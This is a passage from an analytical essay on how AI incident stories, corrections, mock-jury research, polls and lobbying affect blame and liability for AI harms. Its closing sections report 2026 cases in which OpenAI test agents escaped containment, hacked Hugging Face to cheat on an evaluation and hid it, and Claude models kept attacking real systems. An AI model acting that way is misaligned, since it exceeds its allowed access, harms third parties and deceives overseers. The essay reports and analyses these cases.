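Unlike real jurors, these students did not sit through days of evidence or deliberate with each other. Bornstein and colleagues cite a review of mock-jury research that found few differences between students and other adults, or between written summaries and more realistic trials. They also cite an analysis in which publicity had larger effects when more time passed before the trial, whereas the effect Platania and Crawford found was gone after three weeks. The two findings may be compatible, because a figure from an unrelated lawsuit is easy to forget, while a report that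 the defendant covered up pollution changes what jurors think of the company.

### Warnings and corrections

Psychologists have separately studied what happens when people are told that a report is false, not just told to ignore it, as jurors might be. These studies often use stories about accidents or politicians. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later correction said it had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They did so less when the reports also offered arson as another cause.

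This suggests that a correction of Hallevy's version of the Akashi accident should explain that Urada had probably just switched the link between the machines back on, as well as stating that the robot never identified him as a threat. Without another explanation for his death, readers may continue to believe the threat story. Correcting an invented event, such as the massacre of the 29 scientists, doesn't require a replacement explanation because nothing happened.

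Other experiments have measured the effects of corrections on beliefs and attitudes separately. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed Americans corrections of claims Donald Trump had made during the 2016 campaign. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but did not change how much they liked him. In Emily Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016), participants saw damaging false claims about politicians. Those who accepted an immediate correction still rated the politician lower than people who had never seen the claim.

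Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 experiments in 2020 and found that false claims still had a small influence, on average, after they were corrected. The influence was smaller when the source of the claim made the correction, and larger when people had heard the claim repeatedly or the correction came late. Hamilton withdrew his drone story himself about ten days after his talk, which is close to the best case. Fact-checkers were still correcting the story of the 29 scientists more than four years after the clip went viral, and they were not relaying a retraction by Howe.

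A juror might therefore accept that no drone attacked its operator and still feel uneasy about the company that makes the drones. Few lawyers would think to challenge that juror, because the juror doesn't believe anything false.

### How people divide blame with a machine

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied who made the decisions in a story where an AI hacked into bank accounts and caused financial losses. About 160 British and American participants rated the blame of the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100.

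| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides for itself to seek influence, and hacks banks for money | 49 | 73 |

Moving the choice of method from the user to the AI cut the user's blame by 37 points, which is reasonable because the user has done something much less wrong. More surprisingly, in the last two rows, an AI that seeks power received no more blame than one that picked a bad way of following an ordinary request, even though the power-seeking AI is the most frightening version and the closest to a film plot.

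Like the first change in this table, Hallevy's version of the Akashi accident turns a machine that carries out instructions into one that chooses what to do. If the result also holds for physical accidents, the invented calculation would be enough to move blame away from people, and the invented motive might add little.

Carro and Lagnado also tested a version that included the AI's developer. Participants saw the developer as an important cause and lowered their causal ratings of the user, but not of the AI. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the human did what the AI had done, participants treated the human as more of a cause than the AI. Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether people blame humans or automated systems more. Nguyen and colleagues mention one in which people put less blame on the automated member of a driving team when both drivers erred, and another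 in which people blamed automated drivers more.

Separate ratings cannot show who would pay, because a participant can give everyone 100. Nguyen and colleagues had mock jurors divide 100% of the fault, as a real jury might. The cases included a cloned-voice kidnapping scam and a data loss. As the hotel example showed, fault that jurors first assign to the AI can end up with the victim. The study also tested whether jurors adjust their findings to get a particular financial result. The researchers explained the rules to some participants, who saw how much money each party would owe or receive as they typed in percentages. Few participants moved a share across a threshold at which the payment would jump. Those who did gave reasons unrelated to the rule, which resembles Platania and Crawford's finding that participants misjudged what had influenced them.

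In an experiment by Lima and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more. So blaming the machine does not necessarily mean excusing its maker. But judges use percentages of fault to calculate damages, and a person who expects the developer to pay can still assign percentages that leave the victim with part of the loss.

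### Human-like words

Critics of AI journalism often object to wording such as "the model thinks" or "the robot decided". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording affects readers' views of AI. They collected articles explaining language models or the recommendation systems that choose what people see online, and edited each into two versions. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think", and the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The analysis covers 815 Americans, who answered questions about AI before and after reading. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages in one of the two versions.

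The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". Across both technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the last, a question about whether AI will equal human teachers. One group of measures asked who was most responsible for a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Participants ranked the user, the AI system and "the developer or deployer", which was a single option, so the study could not test whether wording shifts blame between the company that builds a system and the business that uses it.

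The other 97 participants read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought much worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing, so a single session of reading can change opinions. But their views of how responsible users and companies are for particular harms barely changed. The data were inconclusive on whether their views of the AI's own responsibility changed. They also described a chatbot conversation in somewhat more human-like terms when using their own words. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor is only 2.7, and they call a similar value weak elsewhere.

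These results are compatible with Carro and Lagnado's, because Hou and colleagues changed the style and kept the facts, while Carro and Lagnado changed who made the decision. Hou and colleagues also used explanatory articles that described no accident or victim. Writing in a headline that a robot "attacked" a guest may do little harm if the article explains that the robot could not see people on the floor. But a story that a robot judged someone to be a threat is a false account of what happened, and the wording experiment is no evidence that such a story is harmless.

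### From one AI to the next

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found in *Algorithmic Transference* that people generalize more from one AI system's failure to other AI systems than from one person's failure to other people. In one of their 13 studies, participants read a news story based on a real case in Arkansas, in which a disabled woman's home care was cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. The story blamed either an algorithm or a person. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked in technology.

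Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are all alike. The gap disappeared when they told participants that different contractors had built the systems and that the systems had little in common, and also when the second system would only advise a person who made the final decision. Participants' knowledge of AI made no difference. In several studies, people who had read about an algorithm's failure were also less willing to apply for benefits that an algorithm would calculate.

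The paper's subtitle says that people "overgeneralize", but whether they do depends on how alike the systems are. The authors argue that government systems are unlikely to resemble each other because agencies build them separately or hire different firms. Chatbots are more likely to be alike, since many companies build products on the same few language models, and a fault in one model may well appear in every product built on it. A reader who hears that one such chatbot gave dangerous advice has some reason to worry about the others.

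In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied moral judgments by having participants read that an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, had deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for late work. In the first study, with about 720 people, the misconduct lowered opinions of all chatbot assistants and of all human assistants, with no significant difference between the two. In the second study, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct lowered opinions of all AIs but not of all humans.

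The paper takes its title from the second result, but the researchers had changed several things at once, including the name, the size of the group and whether everybody rated both humans and AIs. Any of these could have produced the difference. It's also unsurprising that one bad assistant barely affects people's opinion of humanity, since they already know a great deal about humans.

*How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) quotes an abstract reporting experiments in which people read too much into AI failures on tasks that humans find easy, and into successes on tasks that humans find hard. A chatbot that cannot count the letters in a word looks incompetent, though it may be good at law. Anecdotes about AI tend to feature such failures because they are funny.

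These experiments make it plausible that a careful developer could be held liable because of a careless one's reputation. They did not test this, since no participant had to decide a claim against the second system's developer.

### What pollsters asked

The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports an undated poll in which 73% of voters said AI companies should be liable for harms from technology they create. The institute favours tighter control of AI, and the question does not cover the hard cases. Someone could agree that companies should be liable and still think that the developer in the hotel accident should pay only 40%, or only if the guest proves carelessness.

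Pollsters in 2026 asked mostly about safety, speed and control. In June, 9% of 1,690 adults thought rules proposed by AI companies were primarily meant to protect the public (Verasight, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). In September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (Lange, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 2026), and 86% supported independent safety standards for those companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted the government to keep it under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

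Support for safety rules is different from support for lawsuits. A person may favour independent standards because they would prevent accidents, but still think a company that meets them should not have to pay for the accidents that remain.

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey of Americans. People who saw more risk in AI, or who trusted the government more, were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. An alarming story could raise support for regulation by making AI seem riskier, but the survey cannot show this, because people who already wanted regulation may pay more attention to risks.

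### Whether opinion follows incidents

A single poll cannot show the effect of an incident, so the useful polls repeat a question. Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 how far they agree that they support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026 he had 8,551 answers. Gallup (2026) asks once a year whether AI does more harm than good. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports an 11% increase in a year on a similar Quinnipiac question, which presumably means 11 percentage points.

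| Question | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Support for further AI development, from −3 to +3 (Jones) | 0.99 in spring 2024 | 0.46 in May 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Bloomberg) | About 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good, ages 18 to 29 (Gallup) | 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 | 47% in 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Lange) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |

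Jones's analysis shows that support rose until about April 2025 and then fell at nearly a point a year. The peak must have been around 1.4 or 1.5, so support dropped by about one point in 13 months. He expected it to be close to zero by December 2026. Jones concludes that Americans have moved little, and the net fall of half a point over two years does seem small, but that figure combines the rise and the later fall.

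Jones designed the survey to collect comparable answers before, during and after important events, but he did not test for the effect of any particular incident, and the survey is probably too small to detect one. His comparison of men and women implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. With 11 respondents a day, even a comparison of the month before an incident with the month after could not distinguish a change of less than about a quarter of a point from chance. His estimate of the turning point is also imprecise, with a margin of error running from mid-March to late May 2025, and a lot happened in AI during those weeks.

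Small changes in larger polls can also be due to chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated its questions a few months apart with about 1,300 people each time. With samples that size, a percentage near 50 has to change by about four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The three-point rise that Lange reported could be noise, although it brought the figure to its highest since March.

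Even a clear change would have several possible causes. Nguyen and colleagues note that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' systems in 2026. Ortutay and Sanders point out that in the same year some AI company leaders called for a slowdown and data centres became an issue in the midterm elections. Jones found that people explaining their answers increasingly mentioned water or electricity, which stories about rogue robots would not explain.

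### Why mock jurors move more than polls

In an experiment, everyone in the group reads the story, whereas only part of the public does. Suppose a false drone story lowers its readers' support for AI by half a point on Jones's scale, and one American adult in ten reads it. The national average then falls by 0.05, about a fifth of the smallest change his survey could detect in a month. Half of all adults would have to read the story and keep their changed opinion for the survey to detect the effect. If the effect fades within weeks, as the effect of the large award did, even that many readers would not be enough.

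The questions also differ. Bornstein and colleagues' students learned something damaging about the company they were about to judge, whereas pollsters ask about AI in general, and one more story adds little to what people have already heard about it. The kind of question mattered even within a single session of Hou and colleagues' experiment, where articles on catastrophic risk changed readers' minds about AI's effect on society but hardly at all about who is responsible for a particular harm.

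The national average may also stay the same after an incident if Republicans and Democrats change their minds in opposite directions. In Jones's survey, Republicans' support for AI development overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

A story can still do harm in court. Few people in a national poll will have read about a local accident, but a jury comes from the area where it was news. If the hotel's guests and staff live nearby, several jurors might have read that the robot attacked someone, or that the developer hid its tests. Courts question jurors before a trial partly to find such people, but Bornstein and colleagues cite experiments on criminal cases in which this questioning did little to reduce the effect of publicity.

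## Tort-reform campaigns and their counterparts in AI policy

American insurers were advertising to future jurors by 1953. That year the American-Associated Insurance Companies ran four advertisements that alternated between Life and the Saturday Evening Post. In one, a shopper at a grocery checkout looks startled under the headline "Me? I'm Paying for Excessive Jury Awards?" The insurers told readers that generous juries raised the price of everything they bought, and that verdicts set the "going" rate for claims settled out of court. Most claims settle, and both sides bargain based on what they expect a jury to award. A campaign like this could therefore change what many injured people receive even if it changed few verdicts.

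### Insurers, tobacco companies and the lawsuit crisis

Daniels and Martin trace the theme that "we all pay the price" from those advertisements into the 1980s. By 1979 the insurers St. Paul and Aetna had spent at least $10 million on print advertising. In the mid-1980s Aetna ran an eight-part series with titles such as "Sue City, USA", and mailed copies to opinion leaders with a poll it had commissioned and a personal letter from its vice-chairman. In 1986 the Insurance Information Institute, a trade body, budgeted $6.5 million (about $18 million in 2023 prices) for a campaign that it expected to reach 90% of adults.

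The institute's advertisements showed a newborn baby, a forlorn school football player and a worried clergyman, and blamed lawsuits for what each stood to lose. Its stated aim, quoted in *Civil Justice Skewed* (Gottlieb and Doroshow, 2026), was to make people see a "lawsuit crisis" instead of an "insurance crisis". Congressman John LaFalce asked the institute for the facts behind "Even Clergy Can't Escape the Lawsuit Crisis". He found that insurers had not yet paid "one cent" under a court judgment in any of the cases, though they may still have paid for lawyers and settlements. The best-known suit of this kind, *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, supports LaFalce's finding. The parents of a young man who killed himself after pastoral counselling sued the church, and the California Supreme Court ruled for the church in 1988.

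Campaigners also shared a small set of anecdotes. Daniels and Martin list "The Drunk and the Phone Booth", about Charles Bigbee's case, and "The Psychic and the CAT Scan", about Judith Haimes's. The same story could appear five or six times in different places within a year. When critics objected that there was no evidence for a litigation explosion, Walter Olson, who wrote a book called *The Litigation Explosion*, replied in effect that the stories mattered more than the data.

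Much of the money for tort-reform campaigns came from companies that expected to be sued. Gottlieb and Doroshow report that in 1995 the tobacco industry set aside about $5.5 million for the American Tort Reform Association, more than half of the association's budget. The association and a public relations firm, APCO, created local groups called Citizens Against Lawsuit Abuse, which put up billboards where potential jurors would drive past them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, accuses these organisations of posing as grassroots movements. In Corporate Legal Times' *Tort reform counter-attack in Louisiana* (2000), Doroshow says that tobacco money went directly to the Louisiana group, while elsewhere it usually passed through a law firm. She opposes tort reform and co-wrote most of this research, but part of it relies on Philip Morris's own papers, which became public through litigation. Those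 papers are good evidence of who paid but weaker evidence that local members were insincere, since people can believe a message that a cigarette company funds.

The stories reached editorial pages in several ways. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, concentrated on elites, inviting journalists, politicians and professors to conferences and promoting the work of Olson and Peter Huber, whose books made heavy use of horror stories. From the late 1990s, the Washington Legal Foundation bought space on the New York Times's opinion page for advertisements designed to look like columns. In the mid-2000s, the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform set up a wire service and a chain of local court newspapers. Editors also printed the stories without being paid to. The Center for Justice & Democracy says the Wall Street Journal's editorial page was among those that distorted Bigbee's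 case, and it cites a media critic who attacked "Lawsuit Hell", a 2003 Newsweek cover story, for misstating the facts.

### The reformers' case and the trial lawyers' replies

Someone other than the defendant usually pays part of the cost of a lawsuit. An obstetrician whose malpractice premium doubles may raise fees or stop delivering babies. In 2002 the American Medical Association argued that premiums were driving doctors out of practice. Gottlieb and Doroshow write that the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, checked the claim and found no such crisis. But the agency's 2003 report partly supported the doctors' claim. It confirmed scattered shortages of emergency surgery and newborn deliveries, often in rural areas, but concluded that access to care had not suffered widely. "The Lawsuit Crisis is Bad for Babies" therefore exaggerated a real but limited problem.

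Some reformers openly acknowledge the drawback of their proposals. Daniels and Martin quote Lester Brickman, a law professor, who wrote that most tort reforms will keep some claimants out of court who would have won. Someone could accept this in order to discourage a larger number of bad claims. Whether the tradeoff is justified depends on how many claims of each kind a reform removes, which anecdotes can't show.

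Tort reformers also complain that plaintiffs' lawyers benefit from myths. Hantler (2004), in *The Seven Myths of Highly Effective Plaintiffs' Lawyers*, asked readers to look beyond spilled-coffee lawsuits to films and television. He argued that in *A Civil Action*, *The Rainmaker* and *The Practice*, a brave lawyer tells the jury that a great wrong has been done, so the public learns to see trials from the plaintiff's side. These stories do put the audience on the plaintiff's side, but the two films are odd examples of myths that help plaintiffs' lawyers. The lawyer in *A Civil Action* ends up bankrupt, and the one in *The Rainmaker* wins $50 million from an insurer that collapses before paying it.

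Trial lawyers were answering insurers by 1954, when the president of the Texas Trial Lawyers Association spoke to a Lions Club in Tyler to rebut a claims manager who had entertained the club with stories of fraud. Since then, trial lawyers have usually responded by presenting an injured client. Consumer groups brought several injured people, including Bigbee, to Congress in 1986. A sceptic can question the person in such a story, which is not possible with the Grazinski legend. But the stories are still selected, because nobody invites claimants with minor injuries and doubtful cases. Daniels and Martin judge that the replies never matched the reformers' campaigns in money or organisation.

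### Claims, awards and statutes

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, Daniels and Martin's source for the $10 million figure, also tested the insurers' advertisements. Mock jurors who had read one awarded less for pain and suffering than those who had not. This is evidence that an advertisement can lower an award when a juror has just read it and no real money is at stake. A single large award in the news may instead raise awards.

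Daniels and Martin rely mainly on Texas lawyers' accounts of their own practices for evidence about real cases. Plaintiffs' lawyers told them that juries had turned against people with minor injuries. One said that jurors "start off with a presumption that the plaintiff's gold-digging". A defence lawyer agreed, called the campaigns his "silent helper", and said that insurers had responded by offering less. His agreement carries more weight than another plaintiffs' lawyer's would, because he had no grievance to explain.

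But the law was changing too. Texas altered its workers' compensation rules in the early 1990s, and in 2003 it capped noneconomic damages in malpractice cases at $250,000. Lawyers also choose cases based on what they expect from juries. If they drop weaker cases when jurors become hostile, the cases that still reach trial are stronger, and the average verdict may hardly move even though fewer injured people get a lawyer. A study of verdicts alone would then miss this drop in representation, the effect that Daniels and Martin care about most.

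From September to December 1988, Aetna tried out a campaign called "Lawsuit Abuse: Enough is Enough" in St. Louis, Rochester, New Orleans and Denver. A researcher could have tested the campaign's effect by comparing claims and awards in those cities, before and after, with those in similar cities that had not heard the advertisements. Daniels and Martin report no such comparison.

The campaigns' effect on statutes is even harder to establish. Campaigns and new laws both tend to come when insurance premiums jump, because that is when doctors and businesses complain to legislators. Gottlieb and Doroshow note that the American Medical Association's interest in tort reform rises and falls with premiums. States that ran more advertisements might therefore pass more laws even if the advertisements changed no votes. Party control matters too. Tort reform was part of the Contract with America, the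 Republicans' programme for the 1994 elections, and a legislature that Republicans had just won may have passed it without any advertising.

### Money in the AI campaigns

The AI industry's nearest equivalent to tort reform is federal preemption, in which an act of Congress overrides state law. Depending on its wording, such an act can block injured people's lawsuits as well as state safety rules. Gottlieb and Doroshow list TechNet, a trade body for technology executives, among preemption's advocates. Makers of driverless cars have a trade association that lobbies on similar questions. Individual technology companies spend far more on lobbying than their trade bodies do, and that spending covers every subject that concerns them.

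The largest sums have gone to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic gave its millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend them on elections.

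The table lists these sums alongside the older campaigns. The fundraising totals are the groups' own, as reported in two 2026 Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The total for donors is from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The AI figures overlap, so adding them would count some money twice.

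| Who | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance Information Institute, 1986 | $6.5 million | Budget for one advertising campaign |
| Tobacco industry, 1995 | About $5.5 million | Money for the American Tort Reform Association |
| TechNet, 2025 | Nearly $2 million | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Over $140 million | Raised by April 2026 |
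| Public First Action | Over $80 million | Raised by June 2026 |
| AI companies, executives and investors | Over $180 million | Gifts to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 elections |
| All AI super PACs | $79 million | Spending on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections |

Even adjusted for inflation, the AI super PACs' spending was about four times what the insurers spent in 1986. The insurers wanted to change what people thought about lawsuits, whereas the super PACs wanted to elect particular people to Congress, and incident anecdotes are not much use for that. Political Bytes (2026), a news digest, reported in February that the super PACs' advertisements rarely mentioned AI. Some in Illinois praised Democrats for supporting the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law.

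It is also unclear whether the spending worked. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules. Sledge found that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In one of those races, in South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a losing Republican candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

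### What the campaigners cite

People who want more liability tell most of the stories. The trial lawyers' association, now called the American Association for Justice, has filed objections to federal proposals on AI and driverless cars. In *From driverless cars to pesticide immunity*, its chief executive, Lipsen (2026), credits parents with leading the fight over children's safety online. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw a California ballot measure that the coalition said would limit families' ability to sue. It mentioned at least seven families who had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. A letter from state attorneys general, summarised by the Pennsylvania Attorney General, lists six deaths linked to chatbots in five cases, one of them a murder-suicide.

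Support for more liability now comes from the right as well as the left. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Releases New Report on Protecting Children from AI Chatbots* (2026) also cites parents' lawsuits. Florida's Republican attorney general wants companies to pay victims when their chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

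Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, repeats a Reuters story about a Meta chatbot that "lured a stroke victim" to make a fatal trip to New York. In Reuters' account, the man, Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, believed the chatbot was a real woman who had invited him. He fell in a New Jersey car park while hurrying to catch his train, and died of his injuries. He would probably not have been there without the invitation, but a court would also have to ask whether a fall is the sort of harm Meta should have anticipated, a question that the phrase "fatal trip" leaves out.

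The other story, from the New York Times, is about a suicidal teenager whom ChatGPT asked not to leave a noose out. Demand Progress quotes this reply but omits the message before it, in which the boy wrote that he wanted someone to find the noose and try to stop him. In the full exchange, the chatbot seems to be discouraging a cry for help, but the reply alone could pass for clumsy safety advice. The omission therefore favours OpenAI, which the group surely did not intend. The group also omits that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed the boy to a crisis line, a fact that helps the company.

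Companies cite lawsuits too. When Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, the company's lawyers compared her case to "earlier dismissed suits about music, movies, television, and video games" (quoted in teaching slides from George Mason University, 2026). The comparison is accurate but incomplete. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California court threw out a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's records had led a young man to kill himself. But the court relied partly on the absence of any "dynamic interaction" with particular listeners, and a chatbot does interact with its users. *Nally*, the case about church counselling, might have helped the company more, since the court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. The judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims go ahead in 2025. The company has since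 settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no jury will decide which comparison fits.

A petition with about 2,450 signatures, Resistbot's *Pass Federal AI Liability Law to Hold Companies Accountable for AI Hacks*, relies on incidents in which nobody died. It says that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems during tests, and that both developers had deliberately switched off safeguards. The main event is real. Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The petition concludes, "That's negligence." It may be, but testers often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and a court would want to know how carefully they had sealed off the test. The petition also goes further than negligence law by asking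 Congress to make a company responsible whenever its system does something for which a human could face prosecution.

### Claimants, machines and makers

The campaigns are most alike in how they generalise. The insurers wrote of a lawsuit crisis, and Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so the starting number must have been tiny, and the percentage is almost no guide to how common such suits are. Advocates of liability generalise in a similar way when they present a handful of deaths as typical of chatbots.

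Tort-reform stories made claimants look greedy or foolish, and Haltom and McCann argue that talk of too much litigation tends to protect people who already have more. In most AI incident stories, the teller accuses a machine or its maker, and usually has less money than the company accused. The claimants are often bereaved parents, and lobbyists would not want to be seen mocking them. Their stories also come from court complaints with names and chat logs, so they are easier to check than the Grazinski verdict. But a complaint gives only one side's account, which can remain untested if the case settles.

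The AI industry is also divided in a way the insurers of 1986 were not. Anthropic, which could face these lawsuits, has given money to a group that campaigns for stricter rules. AI companies have so far had few large verdicts to cite, while the tort reformers of the 1980s and 1990s had many.

The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) could easily become the industry's version of the McDonald's coffee case. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot was reaching for his dropped phone when the car crashed, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. A Florida jury assigned two thirds of the fault to the driver and one third to Tesla, then added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's share to about $243 million. Someone could retell the case as a man dropping his phone and Tesla having to pay $243 million. Listeners would probably not guess that the driver received none of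 the money, or that the plaintiffs were the woman's family and her boyfriend.

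## Anecdotes in the legislative record

Legislators hear stories from campaigners, reporters and injured people, and some repeat them on the official record. A hearing transcript shows who told a story, when, and to which committee. Witnesses before Congress often testify under oath, which discourages lying, but a witness can honestly repeat a false story. A speech in the Congressional Record, the printed account of debates, is weaker evidence of what colleagues heard, because members may revise their remarks before publication and insert speeches they never gave. Bills often open with findings, a list of facts meant to justify the law. The sponsor's staff usually draft this list, and a legislator can vote for the bill without believing every item on it.

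Legislative records can prove that a lawmaker used a story, but seldom that the story decided a vote. Members also answer to party leaders, donors and voters, and many had made up their minds before the incident. Researchers can at least check what a legislator wanted beforehand and whether colleagues who heard the same story drew the same conclusion.

### Frankenstein and the telephone booth

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission for civil law rules on robots, including rules on who pays when a robot causes damage. Its resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion's statue that came to life, the Golem of Prague and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. The Parliament presented these as fantasies, not incidents, but opening with artificial people makes it easier to imagine a robot as a defendant. Later in the resolution, the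 Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

Nothing in the resolution proves that the monsters inspired its suggestion of legal personality for robots. The Parliament also recommended compulsory insurance like that for drivers, which does not require robots to be legal persons. Mary Shelley's novel could even support holding the developer liable instead, since Victor Frankenstein abandons a creature that then kills people. The Parliament was more careful with Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. It noted that programmers cannot turn them into code, and read them as addressed to the people who design, make and operate robots. In October 2020 it decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

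American legislative records contain legends that people told as fact. An Alaska Legislature file preserves the version of Charles Bigbee's case in which the phone booth's manufacturer might have to pay, while Bigbee himself told a House committee that the President had distorted the case. Such files don't show which version a particular member read.

By autumn 2026, American senators who worried about AI turning on people had little need to cite Frankenstein or Colonel Hamilton's withdrawn drone story, because two companies had reported real incidents.

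### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

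According to OpenAI's statement, nobody at the company told the models to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI had deliberately made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the safeguards it uses for its products, to find out the most they could do. People often treat these as competing claims.

Later evidence strengthened both claims. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents. He testified that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating.

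The evidence about OpenAI's conduct comes partly from its technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. In a negligence case, this alert could matter as much as the earlier crash did in Bigbee's, because it came before the harm and the company knew about it. If the alert concerned only OpenAI's network, the staff could reply that they had no reason to expect an attack on anyone else.

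*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an unnamed OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had been happening for a while and that models under evaluation ran on a system with no monitoring by default. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor for OpenAI, said that nuclear plants often physically disconnect sensitive systems from the internet. A plaintiff's lawyer would use this to argue that OpenAI did not take a known, available precaution.

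OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that in six of the runs its model Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Claude mistook real computers for part of the exercise. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test) than to a fault in what the models were trying to do.

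That description blames the people who ran the tests, which reflects somewhat badly on Anthropic but also protects the product's reputation. The details do not fit it neatly. In all four of its runs, an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, although it too had gone further than Anthropic wanted.

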